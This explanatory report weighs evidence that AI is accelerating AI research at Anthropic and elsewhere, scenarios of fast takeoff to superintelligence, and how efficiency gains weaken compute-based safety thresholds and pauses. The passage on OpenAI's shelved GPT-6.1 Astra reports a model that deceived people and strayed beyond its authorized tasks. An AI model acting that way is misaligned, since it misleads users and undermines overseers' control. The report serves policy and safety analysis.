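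AI still mostly helped people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

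Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The public figures put Anthropic very close to the policy's threshold, with METR's main estimate of the ratio slightly below two. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR used an average over nineteen months that may have been a slow period for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the ratio smaller. However, the redacted evidence may well be stronger than the benchmark trend.

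In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold, a view outsiders learned of almost four months later.

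### Faster researchers still wait for experiments

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. They also need compute to test their ideas, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs rather than research. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple model of this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

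research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A labour value of 4 has the same effect as letting employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If research compute also increases fourfold, progress is four times as fast, because the exponents in the formula add up to one. If only labour speeds up, people spend more of their time waiting for experiments, and progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

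Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. If training compute keeps growing as before, making research progress 2.1 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress would require labour to become 5.3 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would then require labour to be 3.7 times as fast in the first case and 21 times as fast in the second.

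One way to estimate the labour figure is from the amount of code researchers produce. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. The same kind of formula, with an exponent of 0.5, implies that producing eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as fast.

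This result hardly depends on whether code can replace other research work. If it mostly can't, researchers would move their time to other tasks as coding got faster, so an eightfold increase in code would mean that AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. If code is a good replacement, they would code almost all day, and coding would need to be only about four times as fast for the same increase. Labour would be between 2.7 and 3.1 times as fast in both cases.

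The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers now write many small programs they would not have bothered with before. After allowing for this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown at its usual rate, efficiency must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. She gives labour and research compute equal exponents, so labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, and months of fast progress have used up many of them, so she puts the necessary speed-up at roughly 10x, with great uncertainty. She notes that staff reported about 12x.

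The next table puts three estimates of labour speed into Greenblatt's formula.

| Estimate | Labour | Overall progress if research compute follows its old trend | Overall progress if research compute rises above that trend as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.55x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Kwa, for spring 2026 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| Cotra, for autumn 2026 | 10x | 2.7x | 7x |

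Cotra's figure gives more than a doubling because the last row does not allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Better models may explain part of the difference between the rows, since the estimates cover different months. But Kwa's figure can explain METR's result without any further increase in labour speed if Anthropic also gave its researchers 2.5 times as much compute as they would have had under the old trend.

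### The case for research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic sped up largely because it had more compute for research and development. The final training run is only one use of compute in development. Denain and Wu list others, including running experiments at various scales, generating artificial data and training models that the company never releases. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic may still have greatly increased its compute for experiments.

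If AI makes researchers *K* times as fast, they can use *K* times as much compute to test their ideas. When labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, based on Greenblatt's exponents. Splitting METR's 80% in this proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

The argument assumes that extra compute does not become much more expensive as a company uses more of it. In practice, Anthropic would have to rent more chips or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled the amount it used for AI's share to return to 80%. Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher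 who said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

Tadepalli's account requires research compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, and public spending figures cannot show whether it did. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but the total includes serving customers. Steady growth of 4x a year also could not explain an acceleration, because spending would have been growing at that rate before October 2025 too. Data from OpenAI give the account some indirect support. Experiments per researcher there levelled off in 2026 even as code per person rose steeply, as one would expect if faster coders were waiting for chips.

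Tadepalli and METR may agree about what happened. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra research compute, so METR could reasonably count the effects of that compute as effects of AI. For a forecast, though, it helps to separate faster labour from extra compute, because better AI models can keep speeding up labour, but research compute depends on chips, money and competing uses.

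Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular figures on how a company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI, which would make such questions easier to answer. A record of the compute used for experiments since 2024 would most directly test Tadepalli's claim.

### A late arrival of reasoning training

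The writer nostalgebraist proposes an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that does not depend on AI-assisted research. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. On the public index, reasoning models doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, and nobody credited AI assistance because AI agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's pace did not double then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry is not moving at four times its original rate.

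This fits several of METR's findings. METR also thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, and its estimate for all developers together is only 1.4x. The combined trend would naturally bend less if Anthropic was catching up with a change that OpenAI had already made.

However, the switch to reasoning explains 2026 less well. The faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss after April suggests that pretraining also improved, which reinforcement learning cannot explain. METR also saw internal figures for both stages of training and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. If the switch to reasoning was the whole cause, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new slope, whereas a growing contribution from AI should make the line steeper.

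### Google DeepMind's mixed account

Google DeepMind provides a partial comparison, since it also has strong AI tools and long experience with reasoning models. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

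A few weeks later, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He said this in an interview and gave no number, so it is weaker evidence than a measured index. Both statements could still be accurate, because AI could do a lot of the work on each new model even if people would otherwise have done that work nearly as fast.

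The October report also shows that automated coding does not guarantee faster progress. AI came to write a high share of Google DeepMind's code without a visible change in the company's trend of progress, so that share is a poor measure of acceleration.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Cotra's main concern is that better models will speed up Anthropic's research further, which would produce still better models sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Forecasts of the speed-up had been much lower, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this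 finding.

Whether acceleration compounds depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. If each doubling also requires 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes about 70% as long, because the research is done twice as fast. When the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress accelerates until ideas run out or something else holds it back. If each doubling instead requires four times as much research as the last, it takes twice as long, so the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months and progress continues but slows.

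In his November 2026 essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Davidson expresses this as a ratio:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest models, the loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The first example above has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 0.5.

Acceleration is harder when research requires experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of labour while research compute stays fixed makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If each doubling requires 1.4 times as much research as the last, each one takes about 97% as long as the one before, instead of 70%, so progress barely accelerates. By the same formula, the ratio must exceed about 1.8 for doublings to become faster. If efficiency gains also reduce the compute that experiments need, the requirement is between 1 and 1.8.

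More chips can restore the faster loop. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10x a year. But chips take time to produce, so this revenue loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

Today's loop is weaker than either example because people still direct most of the work. Doubling the ability of AI models does not yet double the research they do. METR found a faster pace, which is evidence that AI has begun to contribute, but a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would not by itself show that each improvement speeds up the next.

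### Whether scale inflates the ratio

Estimates of Davidson's ratio may be too high because some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. This effect contributed to past efficiency gains, but it would be mostly absent from a loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson illustrates the correction with invented figures. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

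On a logarithmic scale, 2.5x is 24% less than 3.3x. The same reduction would lower a ratio of 2 to about 1.5, which is still above 1, but a ratio of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and the predicted loop would fade.

Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller. He guesses that companies compare their new methods with those of a few months earlier. If training compute grows 3x a year, it grows only about 1.3x in three months, so scale can inflate each measurement only slightly. Chaining these measurements gives a yearly rate close to the one at constant compute. An estimate that compares today's models with designs from many years ago needs a much larger correction, because advantages such as that of transformers over LSTMs grow with scale.

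The strength of this argument depends on how companies measure their gains, which Davidson does not know. He asks them to publish the data needed to make the correction. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would be a good starting point, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other figures, from METR's assessment.

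## A possible new learning method that needs little compute

AI-assisted research has so far sped up work on existing kinds of language model. The largest jump that people fear would come from a different kind of AI, one that learns more like a brain and needs so little compute that a small team could train it. Nobody has built such a system, so the arguments about it rely on analogies with brains, games and older technologies.

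Steven Byrnes, who doubts the high yearly rates of efficiency gains, sets out the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach human-level AI as he defines it, and that somebody will eventually find a method that does. He thinks superintelligence would then follow within about two years, possibly within a week. He guesses the method is 5 to 25 years away but says nobody knows.

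### A core of intelligence that language models lack

Byrnes's example of human-level ability is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no outside help. Some people can do this, so some learning algorithm makes it possible. He thinks the key part of that algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and it changed little after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with that same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning method nobody has discovered.

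One objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years later than they could have, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a solution can look simple in hindsight and still take a lot of work to discover.

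More people are now looking for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded efforts to find them, and notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling up language models will stop working soon. The funding makes a discovery more likely, but makes it less likely to come from a few people with a few chips.

Another objection is that the brain may rely on many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared, and a partial copy of the brain should be useful too. But researchers don't have to copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that weak early versions will exist, but he doesn't expect them to do anything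 that language models can't already do.

### Learning without imitation

According to Byrnes, language models get almost all their ability from imitating human text. This gives them a fast start, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would learn more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not.

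A brain-like system would need much less preparation for each new task. To get a language model to run a restaurant, a developer might collect the emails of successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn the job by doing it.

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers would combine the two approaches. They could add a huge amount of imitation to an early brain-like system, or use the system alongside a language model. Either would make the new method useful sooner, while it was still weak, and so make progress more gradual.

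Byrnes answered that imitation would interfere with learning. For example, if Bob says something that Alice does not understand, she asks him what he means, and she would learn less if her brain made her repeat his words instead. Greenblatt replied that developers only have to find some way to benefit from human data, whether or not brains use it that way. That condition is easier to meet, and companies with large stores of text would have good reason to try.

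### A training run on ten chips

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips. Running at their peak rate of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips would finish in about 23 days, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. The run would cost something like $13,000 at 2025 prices.

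If the new method only matched today's best models using 2 × 10^22 FLOP, it would need about 1/25,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. That gain would equal about three years of progress, with effective compute growing 25x a year. Byrnes expects the method to perform much better than those models.

In this scenario, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that knowing the location of every large data centre would then help governments only slightly.

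Greenblatt expects the first working versions to be far less efficient. They might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so they would appear first on a large cluster. He predicts that somebody will automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

A gradual arrival is also more likely because large developers test new ideas in small experiments and then scale up the promising ones. This gives at least their own staff some notice, as it did with OpenAI's reasoning models.

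### From obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain after the new method first looked impressive, which is the most unusual part of the scenario. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

Byrnes reasons that a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something language models cannot. By then, he argues, its developers will have solved nearly every problem between it and superintelligence. They could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang". The rise to superintelligence would be fast even if AI did none of the research.

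Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates from one Go program's training record that a tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by 2 to 4 human standard deviations. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects AI systems near the level of top human experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gap would take them nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

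Whether this would slow anyone down depends on how much compute the first skilled version needs. If it needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 300 times as much is 6 × 10^24, less than a third of what GPT-4 used. Even 40,000 times as much is 8 × 10^26, not far above Grok 4's total, so a large company could train the superhuman version almost immediately. If the first version needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 times the original figure, the 300-fold increase takes 6 × 10^27, about twelve times Grok 4's run. The short path depends heavily on Byrnes's guess about compute, which he bases on his views about what the brain computes and does not defend in the essay.

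Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought a smaller sudden gain, worth at least two years of AI progress, was more likely, with about a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance at any time before extreme superintelligence.

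### Why small gains in language models might support a large jump

Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* why he thinks his low estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, less than 10x since 2018, counts in favor of a huge jump.

Some people think that researchers soon bring a machine learning method close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. If so, a new method could go from its first success to nearly its best form in a short time. Small gains after 2018 suggest that language models reached their efficiency limit early. Others think there are always many more improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude. In that case, a new method would visibly improve for years.

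Byrnes says this is not very strong evidence. He thinks the case for a fast rise is stronger with a brain-like method than with language models, because it would not need years of data collection and researchers could quickly repeat experiments that need little compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a rough check of Byrnes's two-year limit, since its small models also take little compute to retrain. At the pace of the first eight months, when training became 15x faster, contestants could remove a 1,000-fold inefficiency in about 20 months. At the later pace of roughly 2x a year, it would take ten years. Byrnes's limit is therefore plausible if neuroscience papers prove as useful as published machine learning techniques were in the contest. The neuroscience papers have not yet led anyone to a working model of the cortex.

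### A new method that continues the old trend

Scott Alexander, by contrast, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that human-level AI may not be far away even if language models fall short of it. He says that a new method could arrive soon, and that progress would probably continue at the same rate when it did.

For the date he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the expected wait for something is as long as the time that has already passed without it. If *T* years have passed since the last discovery of a certain size, the chance of another within *t* years is

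*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance that large is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

These figures depend on which discoveries count as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning models, from 2024. If the next step only has to be as important as reasoning models, the median wait is two years. The rule also doesn't show whether one more discovery of any size would be enough.

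His argument for a steady rate is that developers have no reason to risk a new method while the old one still improves with more compute. If it stopped improving, they would spend a few months trying alternatives they already knew about, then continue from where language models had left off.

However, Alexander also notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies already have the compute. This is a reason to expect a jump, because if the new method is more efficient at large scale, as the transformer was, the first large run would bring the whole gain at once. His prediction fits better with a method that only gets past an obstacle than with one that also needs far less compute.

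### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Byrnes and Greenblatt were continuing an older dispute. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world quickly but continuously, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change when AI reached roughly human level. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes how Christiano and Yudkowsky met on a chat server in September 2021 to work out where they differed.

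Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so everyone would notice it. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

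Yudkowsky thinks the economy could look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence. Byrnes agrees but thinks Yudkowsky overrates the role of self-improvement. Byrnes thinks an AI that can do excellent AI research is already good at everything else, so the critical step has already happened by then.

Progress can be fast enough to fail Christiano's test without any sudden jump. In Tom Davidson's model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress is continuous throughout, but output might not have time to double over four years before it doubles in one.

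The growth of the world economy doesn't yet show whether the change will be gradual or abrupt, because neither kind of doubling has begun. Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for Christiano's gradual view, because he considers it about twice as likely on that view as on Yudkowsky's. By that estimate, someone who was 90% sure of an abrupt change before considering the investment should be about 82% sure afterward.

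### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for evidence of sudden progress outside AI. It measured each advance by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress, so it is 95 years early. The investigation counted anything more than 10 years early as a discontinuity and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

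In 38 trends, they found 63 events that caused discontinuities. Ten of these events were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
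| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

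The estimated size of some jumps depends on the assumed trend. If ship sizes were following a steepening curve rather than an exponential one, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

The transatlantic flight resembles Byrnes's scenario most closely. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way, at about four times the speed of the best ships. A brain-like method might likewise improve unnoticed until it could do something that language models cannot. But anyone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

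Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that a jump often marks the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of these at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. A forecaster who has just seen a jump should therefore not assume that the old pace will return.

Critics of the gradual view say it assumes too low a base rate for jumps. One critic reviewed the histories of about 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, plausibly had a big discontinuity, far above the 5% that gradualists had been discussing. A defender of the lower figure replied that the question is whether a jump will happen around human level, not at some point in the history of AI. Some of the 12 were also just the first working version of a technology, such as powered flight.

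How common discontinuities appear in AI Impacts' data depends heavily on the measure. Large, robust discontinuities occurred in 32% of its trends, but at a rate of only about 0.1% per year in the average trend. Grace also estimates that about 14% of all progress came from such events. This last figure is the most relevant because it approximates the chance that a jump carries a technology past any particular level.

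The figure could be too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Discontinuities were also much rarer in overall performance, which people work hard to improve, than in incidental features such as the size of a ship. But for planning safety measures, the figure could easily be too low. With effective compute growing 25x a year, a jump of ten years' progress would take roughly a 100-trillion-fold efficiency gain. A 25,000-fold gain would not count as even a small discontinuity in the survey, yet it would remove three years of preparation time.

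### Signs to look for and the warning they give

Byrnes's view would gain support if language models stopped improving while still far from able to run large projects alone, despite more compute and training. It would gain much more support if a small model of a new kind learned, from little data, to do something the best language models could not. It would lose support if a language model built a billion-dollar company without human help, or if a brain-like method spent years as a useful but mediocre product on large clusters.

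Evidence since he wrote has mostly supported his critics. The longest tasks that language models can complete have grown from about two hours to at least twelve, and METR credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. This weakens his claim about the limits of language models, but a far more efficient method may still be possible, and AI systems that are better at research might find one sooner.

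The next table compares the warning each view allows with the 18 months that a monitoring system might take to build.

| View | First clear sign | Time from the sign to the outcome | Result if an 18-month project starts at the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A new method does what language models cannot | 0 to 2 years to superintelligence | From 18 months late to 6 months early |
| Greenblatt | A new method automates much of AI research on a large cluster | Over a year to superintelligence on a gaming chip | At most 6 months late |
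| Davidson | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | About 4 years to significantly superhuman AI | About 30 months early |
| Christiano | World output grows about 19% a year | At least 4 years before output starts to double in a year | At least 30 months early |

Greenblatt's row may be too optimistic, because the system on the large cluster could itself be dangerous. In Byrnes's scenario, the first sign may never become public. Developers of a cheap method would be under little pressure to earn revenue and would gain more from improving the system than from releasing it, so superintelligence could arrive while they were still testing.

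AI could not do much to shorten the safety work either. Byrnes expects that a brain-like system able to help with alignment research would find inventing superintelligence easier than that research. Tests would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test of a dangerous skill and learn the skill later. He concludes that researchers must prepare before the method looks relevant, and he studies the brain because it is the closest available example of what he expects.

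## Compute thresholds, pauses and tests when progress speeds up

Legislators and AI companies have mostly tied safety measures to something they can quantify, such as the compute used in a training run or a model's score on a test. Efficiency gains weaken these measures by letting a developer reach a dangerous capability without crossing a compute limit. They also shorten the time between when a model crosses a limit and when it reaches the danger that the limit was meant to guard against.

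### Legal thresholds in training compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, 机器之心 reports.

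*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute appealed to lawmakers as a basis for regulation. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and scaling laws let them roughly predict what a run will produce. Lawmakers could also limit the rules to a few rich companies. But all of this assumes that capability rises mainly with the scale of pretraining.

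Suppose a capability needs *F* FLOP when a law takes effect, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the capability needs

*F* / *g*^*t*

The following table applies this to a capability that at first needed 10^26 FLOP. The 3x and 6x rates are the usual estimates of yearly efficiency gains, and 16x is the median rate of catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025.

| Years after the law | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
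|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in 25 months. The same fall takes 15 months at 6x a year and 10 months at 16x. This catch-up rate matters most if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability under supervision, because the first developer to reach it may be above the compute threshold while those who follow are below it.

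Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 to 10^25. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when the governor signed the bill in September 2025 needed about 2.7 × 10^25 by December 2026 if efficiency improved 3x a year, or 1.2 × 10^25 if it improved 6x a year. A 10^25 threshold would therefore be a little stricter than the original was at signing, but at 6x a year that margin would be gone by early 2027.

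### Record-setting models under the line

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many had used considerably less. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training, so it is comparable with California's definition, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

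Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even without limiting its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate artificial data and do reinforcement learning. But SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, and does not mention the experiments that made the training efficient.

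In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods found in 2026 had since tripled efficiency. If so, a developer using those methods could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

Anthropic still has some duties under SB 53 despite the disclosure. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But developers must publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so a company could release a record-setting model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP without one. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have none of these duties, however dangerous its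 model was.

SB 53 has no trigger based on capability. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, so changing the threshold takes a new law. The Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

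The EU has more ways to respond. A model also qualifies if technical evaluations show high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements make this necessary, but it had not changed the 10^25 figure by July 2026.

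Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that plans a 10^26 FLOP run therefore has to report it before the run is over, though it can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute. If a model is below the threshold, somebody has to evaluate it to find out whether it qualifies. Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because regulators have too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model.

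International agreements have the same weakness. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposed deal in which countries would share better training methods openly because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If training efficiency improved 6x a year, after two years the same capability would take about 800 chips, which are much easier to hide.

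### Three pauses in three months

Companies can also slow down voluntarily, and two did in the autumn of 2026. Before they did, Pachocki wrote in a September essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay.

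Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

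In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

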